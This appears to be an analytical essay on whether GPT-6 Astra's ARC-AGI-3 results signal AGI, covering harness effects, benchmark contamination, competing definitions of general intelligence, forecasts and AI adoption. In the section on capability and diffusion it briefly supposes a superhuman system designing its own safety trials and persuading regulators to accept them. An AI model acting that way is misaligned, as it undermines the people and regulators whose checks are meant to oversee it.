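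The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% adapter score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol. The adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can master the games at all.

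A harness can also contain part of the solution. In ARC Prize's earlier tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The designers had supplied a strategy that worked on some games, and the model could not find one for the rest. That does not explain Astra's 99.9%, because the adapter supplies general memory features rather than strategies for the games. TNW notes that any developer can use those features.

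### What Astra's score shows about generality

ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need many more actions than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now considers the result meaningful progress toward generalization. It does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Chollet reviewed that analysis before publication.

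The result weakens Chollet's earlier case against language models more than this verdict suggests. In 2024 he told Patel that he would change his mind if a model adapted on the fly to something truly absent from its training data. Astra appears to have done that. He can still argue that pretraining alone did not produce the ability. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without step-by-step reasoning still do poorly on even the first benchmark. But claim (c), that today's methods with ordinary refinements suffice for general intelligence, has always allowed for reasoning models. Skeptics who expected all systems built on language models to fail at such games were wrong.

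The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does not discuss this in its analysis. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that models would saturate the benchmark in about a year and that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it. The differences between the public and private games make such preparation harder but do not rule it out. A better check would be to test Astra, with the same memory features, on new games in an unfamiliar format.

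There is also little evidence that the gain carries over to work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating a workflow with several steps. According to TNW, Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index then used by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm introduced a harder version the next day, so the old one may have missed some of the improvement. But the eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 did not bring a similar rise everywhere.

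Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and said the key question was how robust its new ability is. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He felt vindicated because Astra's notes describe each game in a compact symbolic code that tracks objects, positions and planned moves. Astra came up with this notation during the games, which supports Marcus's view that symbolic models of the world are useful but counts against the idea that developers have to build them in by hand.

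### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used failures to argue that reasoning models have a limit. They gave puzzles of adjustable size to pairs of models, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its standard model V3. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but that both kinds of model eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations".

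A reply published the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), disputed that these were failures of reasoning. One objection is that a model that has to list every move in a puzzle's solution may run out of space even if its method is correct. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15.

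A small error rate would produce a collapse even with unlimited space. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the solution, it solves 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve, even though its understanding and its reliability per move stay the same. Many people who know the method would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, so the premise about human failure is doubtful too.

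Another objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, six or more pairs of travelers cannot get across under the rules if the boat holds only three people. A model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. A further objection in the reply is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution can be one simple step repeated many times.

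These objections show that the results do not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning, but they do not show that the models reason well. When the Apple researchers gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, performance did not improve. A proponent can reply that the models therefore had trouble carrying out the method, not finding it. A skeptic can answer that following a known procedure exactly is part of reasoning, and that a simple program does it perfectly. So part of their disagreement is about whether reasoning includes carrying out long procedures without errors or tools.

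The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that prints the moves. That removes the length problem but introduces contamination, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi. Accepting a program as the answer to a newly invented puzzle would avoid both problems.

The reply's acknowledgments credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with "the bulk of the writing". This doesn't affect whether the reply's objections are right, since anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution.

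### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a corrected version of SWE-bench, the software repair test mentioned in Patel's dialogue. Companies widely used it to measure progress in coding. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, calling it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

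According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI also audited 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected working solutions. The flawed problems make up 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The rate among the problems not audited is probably lower, because the auditors chose the 138 for their difficulty.

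Contamination makes models look better than they are, while faulty tests make them look worse. The two defects can also interact, because if a test checks for a detail that the description leaves out, a model can pass it reliably only by having seen the original repair or by guessing the habits of the person who wrote it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore be evidence of memory rather than skill.

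OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws as well. The rise could reflect better programming ability, exposure to the public tasks, or both. A proponent who cites it as evidence of ability should also show a similar rise on recent, unpublished tasks.

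### Teaching to the test

Skeptics often complain that developers teach to the test. The complaint is fair when preparation raises the score much more than it raises performance on comparable tasks the developer did not prepare for. Training on the same type of task is not enough to justify the complaint, because a model trained on a million varied programming problems may get better at programming in general, as a student would.

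We can find out by giving the model a new test of the same ability. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and its score fell from 53% on that benchmark to 3.0% on the second. The fall supports the complaint about ARC-AGI-1, although the second benchmark is also harder, which caused some of the fall. We don't yet know whether the complaint applies to Astra.

Choosing among test runs can raise a score without any more training. TNW reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for when a company repeats an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. Some of the changes favored Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and he proposed requiring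 companies to say what changed when they revise a figure.

ARC Prize's table lists six adapter scores for Astra, one for each reasoning setting. They range from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the best setting adds about three points at most, while the choice of harness adds 37 points.

### Moving the goalposts

Proponents complain that skeptics name a task AI cannot do, then name a harder one when AI does it. The complaint is fair if a skeptic said beforehand that success would show an ability, then denied that AI had the ability without showing that a premise of the original claim did not hold. It is unfair if the skeptic said only that failure would show a lack of ability, because a system could pass a test that any general intelligence would pass without being one itself.

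*System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) argued in advance that success on ARC-AGI would require models that "genuinely implement System 2 reasoning", meaning slow and deliberate thought. Anyone who accepted that in 2024 can now concede that models reason in this sense, or argue, as ARC Prize partly does, that overfitting produced the scores. They cannot fairly say that the benchmark never measured reasoning without explaining what they got wrong.

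ARC Prize has mostly been careful about what its tests prove. It says it made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and its paper describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that requires new tests. However, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports a bolder claim from the foundation, which its title repeats. Chollet said more cautiously that rapid gains would be real progress toward AGI, and ARC Prize said the same after Astra.

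The first benchmark remained hard for AI for about five years, the second for little more than a year and the third for less than six months. This trend favors proponents, although part of the reason may be that companies now prepare for such tests. A skeptic who predicts only that someone will always be able to write another hard test is unlikely to be proved wrong. Predicting how long the next test will remain hard would be more informative.

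*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop a definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Marcus made that bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, so he did not invent the requirements in response to Astra. Some of them could still be too demanding for a test of AGI, as Forrester also argues.

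People who announce AGI can relax the standard for it. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do better than people "at most economically valuable work". Yet Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. Astra's results on unfamiliar games do not show that it meets the charter's definition, and its scores on office tasks suggest that it does not.

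## What "general intelligence" means

OpenAI's president suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI might have arrived, and Forrester declared that it had. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and Marcus disputes that it is one. They all had access to much the same test results, so they may disagree about the system, about what "AGI" means, or about both. Five positions on the term recur in the debate, and Astra fares differently under each.

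### Success across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula adds up an agent's success in all of them:

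Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit program has 1/1,024 the weight of one with a 10-bit program.

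Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody considers 58 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

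On this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for handling input from human senses. Their definition provides a scale but sets no threshold for AGI.

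Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

### How weights decide rankings

Any definition that combines many abilities into one score has to weight them. Suppose system A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by 0.69 to 0.56. With the weights swapped, B wins by 0.64 to 0.41. The order flips when the weight on the first environment falls below 5/9. Further testing cannot determine which order is right, because both rankings use the same scores.

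In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Chess, for example, takes fewer bits to describe in a language with built-in commands for boards and pieces. Switching languages changes the length of each description by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change how agents rank, but they expected it to have little effect on highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple.

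Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any strategy a computer can follow, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. Under other weights, AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original weights, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. One of their constructions puts most of the weight on an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from a chosen routine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Such weights are contrived, but at the time nobody had found a principled way to rule them out.

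*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a more practical problem. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments need longer descriptions. Describing the task of running a hospital would presumably take far more than 100 bits, so skill at it would barely affect the score.

The choice of weights does not matter if one system does at least as well as another on every task. Alexander says GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, and if he is right, any set of weights will rank GPT-6 higher. Comparing an AI with a person is harder because each is much better than the other at some tasks.

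### Efficiency at acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet gives a formula for his idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Simplified, a system's score on one task is

value of the task × skill reached × difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Prior knowledge is what the system already has at the start that helps with the task, and experience is the useful new information it receives while practicing. Generalizing is difficult when behavior that works in practice sessions has to change a lot for the test. Chollet measures these three quantities as information, relative to the shortest program that solves the task, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

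Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.6, the denominators (prior knowledge plus experience) are 0.4 and 0.8, so the first system scores twice as high. Developers can always raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more practice, so the denominator discounts both.

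Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learners, because slow ones miss rewards, but it gives full credit for abilities an agent had from the start. A system with a huge store of relevant knowledge could therefore score high on their measure and low on Chollet's. Legg and Hutter also exclude computational efficiency, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

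Chollet accepts that the weights he assigns to tasks are a choice. They set what he calls a "subjective frame of reference", and he recommends giving weight only to tasks that matter to people. He regards generality as a matter of degree and does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. For example, most people would still call a brilliant old surgeon intelligent after she had become slow to learn new techniques.

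### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the total score, and an AGI scores 100%.

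| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks are often easy for people, such as recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day. Physical skills do not count. A perfect score requires mastery of every domain, so many well-educated adults would probably fall short.

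Hendrycks and colleagues grant that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the score, GPT-5 would get 68%. The averaging method matters even more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in all domains and compares models under different averaging exponents. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents penalize weaknesses more heavily. With an exponent of ½, GPT-5's 57% falls to about 49%. The geometric mean of its ten scores is zero, because one of them is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to form lasting memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

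*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting psychologists, who already have a definition. In people, scores on very different mental tests are correlated, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Because of this correlation, a short test can reveal something about a person's other abilities. Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 that a computer might consist only of routines written for the test questions and be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed list of questions and by telling testers to reword the questions they use. This makes cheating harder, but it does not show that scores in the ten domains predict an AI's other abilities as well as they predict a person's.

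Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, so proponents of scaling have a standard that at least one prominent skeptic has publicly accepted.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to work largely on its own and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring something else, and that their score does not directly predict automation. An AI might run most offices but lose points on their test because it has no sense of rhythm. Another might match an educated adult in all ten domains but lack the specialized knowledge that employers pay for.

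The meaning of "most" in the charter again depends on how tasks are weighted. They could be weighted by the number of different tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. These weights also change as AI improves, because work that a machine can do almost for free soon makes up a smaller share of what people are paid for. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the work of 2026 but not at most of the work people are still paid for in 2036. Højer and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI has also tied a definition of AGI to profits. On that definition, a price war could delay AGI by reducing profits, even if the technology stayed the same.

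The charter is clearer than the educated-adult definition about how independently a system must work. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, the educated-adult definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### LeCun's denial

LeCun denies that any intelligence is general, including human intelligence, which he regards as highly specialized. Chollet similarly observed in 2019 that people are very good at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four.

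A counting argument supports this. There are 2^(2^60) possible rules that answer yes or no to each 60-bit input. A brain or computer whose complete description fits in 10^16 bits can embody at most about 2^(10^16) of them. Since 2^60 is about 10^18, almost all the rules are out of its reach, however it learns.

This rules out a system that can learn everything, but most proponents expect only a system about as versatile as a person. Chollet starts from the same premise and concludes that researchers should aim for the human range of tasks. LeCun's denial therefore has no bearing on whether language models can cover that range. He thinks they cannot, but for a different reason, which is what they fail to learn about the physical world.

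### GPT-6 Astra under the five positions

| Position | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success across environments | It mastered many unfamiliar games, a tiny sample of all environments | A place on a scale that has no threshold for AGI |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most game levels, but outsiders don't know how much related training it had | Unknown |
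| Well-educated adult | The 2025 paper scored no model later than GPT-5 | Not above 90% if memory storage still scores zero |
| Most economically valuable work | It failed many realistic office tasks | Apparently not |
| No intelligence is general | None needed | No, and no other system could qualify |

None of these results supports the claim that Astra is an AGI, though two are unresolved. The comparison with an educated adult depends on what counts as part of the system. With notes saved by its harness, Astra could presumably recall yesterday's address. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness, but someone testing the whole product could fairly give it some credit for memory.

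### Banning the word

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether an argument is merely about a word. The parties stop using the word and its synonyms and try to restate their disagreement. If they still dispute a sentence that doesn't use the word, and that sentence was part of the original argument, they disagree about more than language. Otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.

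Chalmers illustrates verbal disputes with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether he goes around the squirrel. He passes to its north, east, south and west, but never gets behind its back. Once people say which of these they mean by "around", they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers allows that the test may fail for a few concepts so basic that no other words can replace them. People routinely define AGI in other words, so it is not one of these concepts.

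Suppose we discuss whether Astra is an AGI without using the words "AGI", "general", "intelligent" or "human-level". Both sides can accept that Astra learned unfamiliar games with few actions, that it failed many office tasks and that its parameters do not change while it works. LeCun's disagreement with people who talk about general intelligence also mostly disappears, because he can say that no system learns every possible task and they can still say that some system may learn nearly everything people can.

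However, skeptics and proponents would still disagree about several sentences:

- Astra would do as well at new games in an unfamiliar format as it did at ARC Prize's.
- An agent that saves notes but never updates its parameters can learn a job over several months as well as a new employee can.
- More compute and ordinary refinements will produce a system that does most paid office work without supervision.

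The last sentence is close to claim (c) for office work, without the disputed word. The argument about scaling is therefore more than a dispute over definitions, although the argument about whether AGI has already arrived is largely that. People may also disagree about which abilities should trigger a law or a contract clause. How much weight to give each ability is a choice that depends on what the law or contract is for.

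The survey by Højer and colleagues suggests that agreement on criteria would not end the factual dispute. More than 80% of the researchers chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning as relevant to intelligence, with no significant differences between fields. But they were divided on whether the language models of the time had these abilities, with 54% saying the models lacked generalization, 55% adaptability and 59% reasoning. Some of this disagreement may again be about words, because respondents could mean different things by "reasoning". The researchers also had no agreed way to settle the matter, as 62% thought no adequate test of intelligence existed.

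### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) doubt that more data will resolve such disagreements, which they trace to two conceptions of intelligence that researchers rarely state. Realists believe intelligence is a single universal capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists believe it is many separate capacities, each tied to the surroundings in which it developed, and reject any overall ranking.

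A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has traveled. This works well in featureless terrain but would fail badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways, while a pluralist would say that the common problem exists only in the observer's description.

The two groups also read the same scaling curves differently. A realist takes steady gains on many kinds of task as a sign that models are converging on one underlying capacity. Oldenburg and colleagues cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) as an example, which called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI and treated its failures as missing components that engineers could add. A pluralist takes the curves to show that large datasets contain enough regularities to match many kinds of text, and that developers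 have optimized their models for tests people happened to choose. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's remark that people might as well credit the first monkey to climb a tree with progress toward landing on the moon.

Oldenburg and colleagues connect this to two philosophers of science. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists' theoretical frameworks determine what they count as significant evidence. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what people see depends partly on what they already believe. In his best-known example, Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watch the dawn together, and Tycho sees the sun rise while Kepler sees the earth turn toward it.

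This explains why each side finds its own reading of the curves obvious, but evidence could still favor one of them, as astronomers' observations eventually favored a moving earth. Realists and pluralists should expect different results from AI. If a single capacity underlies the gains, training on mathematics and code should help in unrelated fields. If developers are only optimizing for particular tests, the gains should mostly stay close to what the systems were trained on. The evidence so far is mixed. A single factor explains most of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different benchmarks, which fits realism, though developers may have improved many skills at once. Astra's huge gain on unfamiliar games came without a comparable gain on a general index, which fits pluralism better.

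The two conceptions also match the camps in the scaling debate poorly. Oldenburg and colleagues list ARC-AGI as a realist benchmark, but its creator is skeptical of language models and rejects any absolute scale of intelligence. Marcus, another skeptic, put his name to a definition with a single overall score. A pluralist could also expect scaling to succeed, one skill at a time. Oldenburg and colleagues do allow for intermediate positions by presenting the two conceptions as the ends of a spectrum.

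They also admit that if pluralism defines intelligence as whatever works in a creature's own surroundings, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word "loses discriminatory power". They suggest comparing systems by other properties instead, such as efficiency or the danger they pose to others. This is, in effect, Chalmers's ban on the word "intelligence". A pluralist who adopts the ban can still ask whether AI will soon do most paid work, and so must still answer the proponents of scaling.

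### How definitions move the forecasts

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass several tests, including school-level mathematics and an old video game. The one on the first general AI system sets harder tests, including a long conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a model car. On July 26, 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. The two groups were probably similar, so the definitions likely account for most of the four-year gap.

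The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), where an AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Roughly combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

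The institute's date for experts is about 18 years later than Metaculus's date for the stronger system, but the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, whereas the institute surveyed selected experts and superforecasters, who may expect slower progress on any definition. The institute's dates also leave out the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. To measure the effect of the definition alone, someone would have to ask the same people about all three definitions.

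## Limits on ability and limits on effects

People who ask when AGI will arrive may want to know what AI will be able to do, or how soon it will change their work. In the survey that gave 2047 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence, the median date for full automation of labor was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review the research organization RAND published in April 2026, says that automating labor requires deployment as well as ability. But it also lists the 69-year gap as an effect of question wording, so the gap is a poor guide to how long adoption would take.

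The review, whose text language models mostly drafted under human direction, divides disagreements about AGI into three questions:

- Capability: Will today's methods reach AGI if developers scale them up, or does AGI need fundamentally new ones?
- Diffusion: Once AI has such abilities, how quickly will people adopt it, and how quickly will it change the economy?
- Takeoff: Once AI matches people at key intellectual tasks, how quickly will it improve further, especially by speeding up its own development?

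The question of whether AI will hit a ceiling is about its capabilities, not how quickly it changes the economy. Those the review calls "economic skeptics" may expect AGI soon but think that regulation, the cost of reorganizing companies and public opposition will delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later. The small productivity gains Marcus cites support their view that AI's economic effects will spread slowly. Those gains are evidence of limited capability only if they are small because the models are weak, rather than because organizations are slow to change.

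### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two works from April 2025 show how much people can disagree about besides capability. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, in which rapid gains in ability lead to AI systems that automate AI research. RAND's review calls it the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. That view has three premises:

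- Today's designs need only incremental improvements to reach AGI.
- AI systems that do AI research will make further progress much faster.
- Society will adopt the results quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to matter a great deal, but in the way electricity and the internet did. Their argument also has several premises:

- Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own timescale.
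- Benchmarks measure progress in methods and predict economic effects poorly.
- In fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind ability, because organizations and regulators change slowly.
- "Superintelligent" AI, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages. Language models are the method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to create simple apps. Further change comes when people adapt what they do to the technology, for instance by making software tailored to one person.

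Even if both groups agreed that by 2028 an AI will be able to do any office task that requires only a computer, they could disagree about how soon hospitals will use it. A hospital would have to settle who is liable if the system misses a tumor, get approval, connect the system to its records and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such steps to take a long time. People who expect rapid diffusion reply that a capable enough system could do much of this work itself, and that competition would push hospitals to move quickly. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though opening an account is far easier than reorganizing a hospital.

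The disagreement about effects is harder to separate from the one about ability if the system is far better than people at nearly everything. Such a system might design its own safety trials and persuade regulators to accept them, so past delays would be a weaker guide to future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by rejecting the usual idea of superintelligence. Their forecast therefore depends on a claim about the upper range of ability, though it doesn't require AI to stay below human level.

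*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) is explicit that its thesis does not rest on disappointing models. It tells readers who were drawn to the thesis by GPT-5's shortcomings that they might not quite understand it. It also describes its worldview as almost tautological, and says that contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them. Such a worldview is hard to test unless its supporters say how much adoption, and how soon, would count against it.

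*AI 2027* depends less on widespread adoption than its third premise suggests. An AI company can use its own models for research even while hospitals are still negotiating over liability. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against the scenario's account of research, though it counts against rapid economic change. Some of the two works' authors have since written a joint statement of what they agree on.

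### Adoption and output in 2026

Outside the AI industry, the evidence so far favors slow diffusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

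The survey covers years in which most available models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Productivity figures also miss some benefits. In another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people would have demanded far more money to give up chatbots than AI companies earned from the chatbots. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity because factories first had to reorganize around it. Some economists expect AI to follow this pattern, called the productivity J-curve. The J-curve could explain why gains are small now, but it doesn't show that large ones will follow, because productivity would also stay flat if AI never had much effect.

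Coding is the best place to look for rapid adoption, since programmers can start using a new tool the day it comes out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the code-hosting site GitHub was processing 275 million commits a week by mid-2026, and Claude Code produced 4.5% of the public ones. A commit is a saved change to a program. It may add a major feature or correct a typo, so commit counts measure activity rather than finished software.

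Anthropic allows a closer comparison between activity and results. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* the company's claim that the code each engineer contributed per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Much of that code is meant to improve the company's models, but METR estimates that those models were improving at only about twice their earlier rate. The two figures cover different periods, and code is only one input to a model. Even so, the difference is too large for the volume of code to be a sensible measure of progress.

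Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how this can happen. If a task takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose writing code once took half the time needed to build a model and is now 45 times faster. The whole project is then only 1.96 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. To make the project ten times faster, the company would also have to speed up that other half by a factor of 5.6.

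At Anthropic, much of the remaining work is checking and directing agents. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the company's October study of its workforce, notes that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

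These delays occur at a company with expert staff and strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, so we can't blame them on reluctant managers or hospital regulators. The delays may partly reflect a limit on ability, because people could check less if agents made fewer mistakes. But even a very reliable agent needs someone to tell it what the company wants. If agents become more reliable and still spend most of their time waiting, ability was not the main obstacle.

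### Why AI researchers would weaken the skeptics' case

Many skeptics expect AGI to take decades because they think it needs a new idea, and such ideas have been rare. But they were rare when only people were looking for them. Suppose today's researchers would need 20 years on average to find the missing idea, and AI increases research effort tenfold. If discoveries rise in proportion to effort, the expected wait falls to two years. If they rise only with the square root of effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, it falls to about six.

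RAND's review describes a stronger form of skepticism that would block this argument. On this view, current systems lack general intelligence and also can't invent the designs that would have it, because that takes creative leaps they can't reliably make. The skeptic must also assume that people are short of promising ideas. If they already have such ideas but lack the time to test them, AI that only writes code and runs experiments could speed up the search without inventing anything.

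Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will be good at improvements that benchmarks can measure but worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. They add that an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might still come across an algorithm that lets models update their parameters during use. That would remove one of the main reasons for thinking language models are a dead end.

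### What could hold AI research back

AI systems doing research would still need computers to run experiments. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. The one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips was inconclusive.

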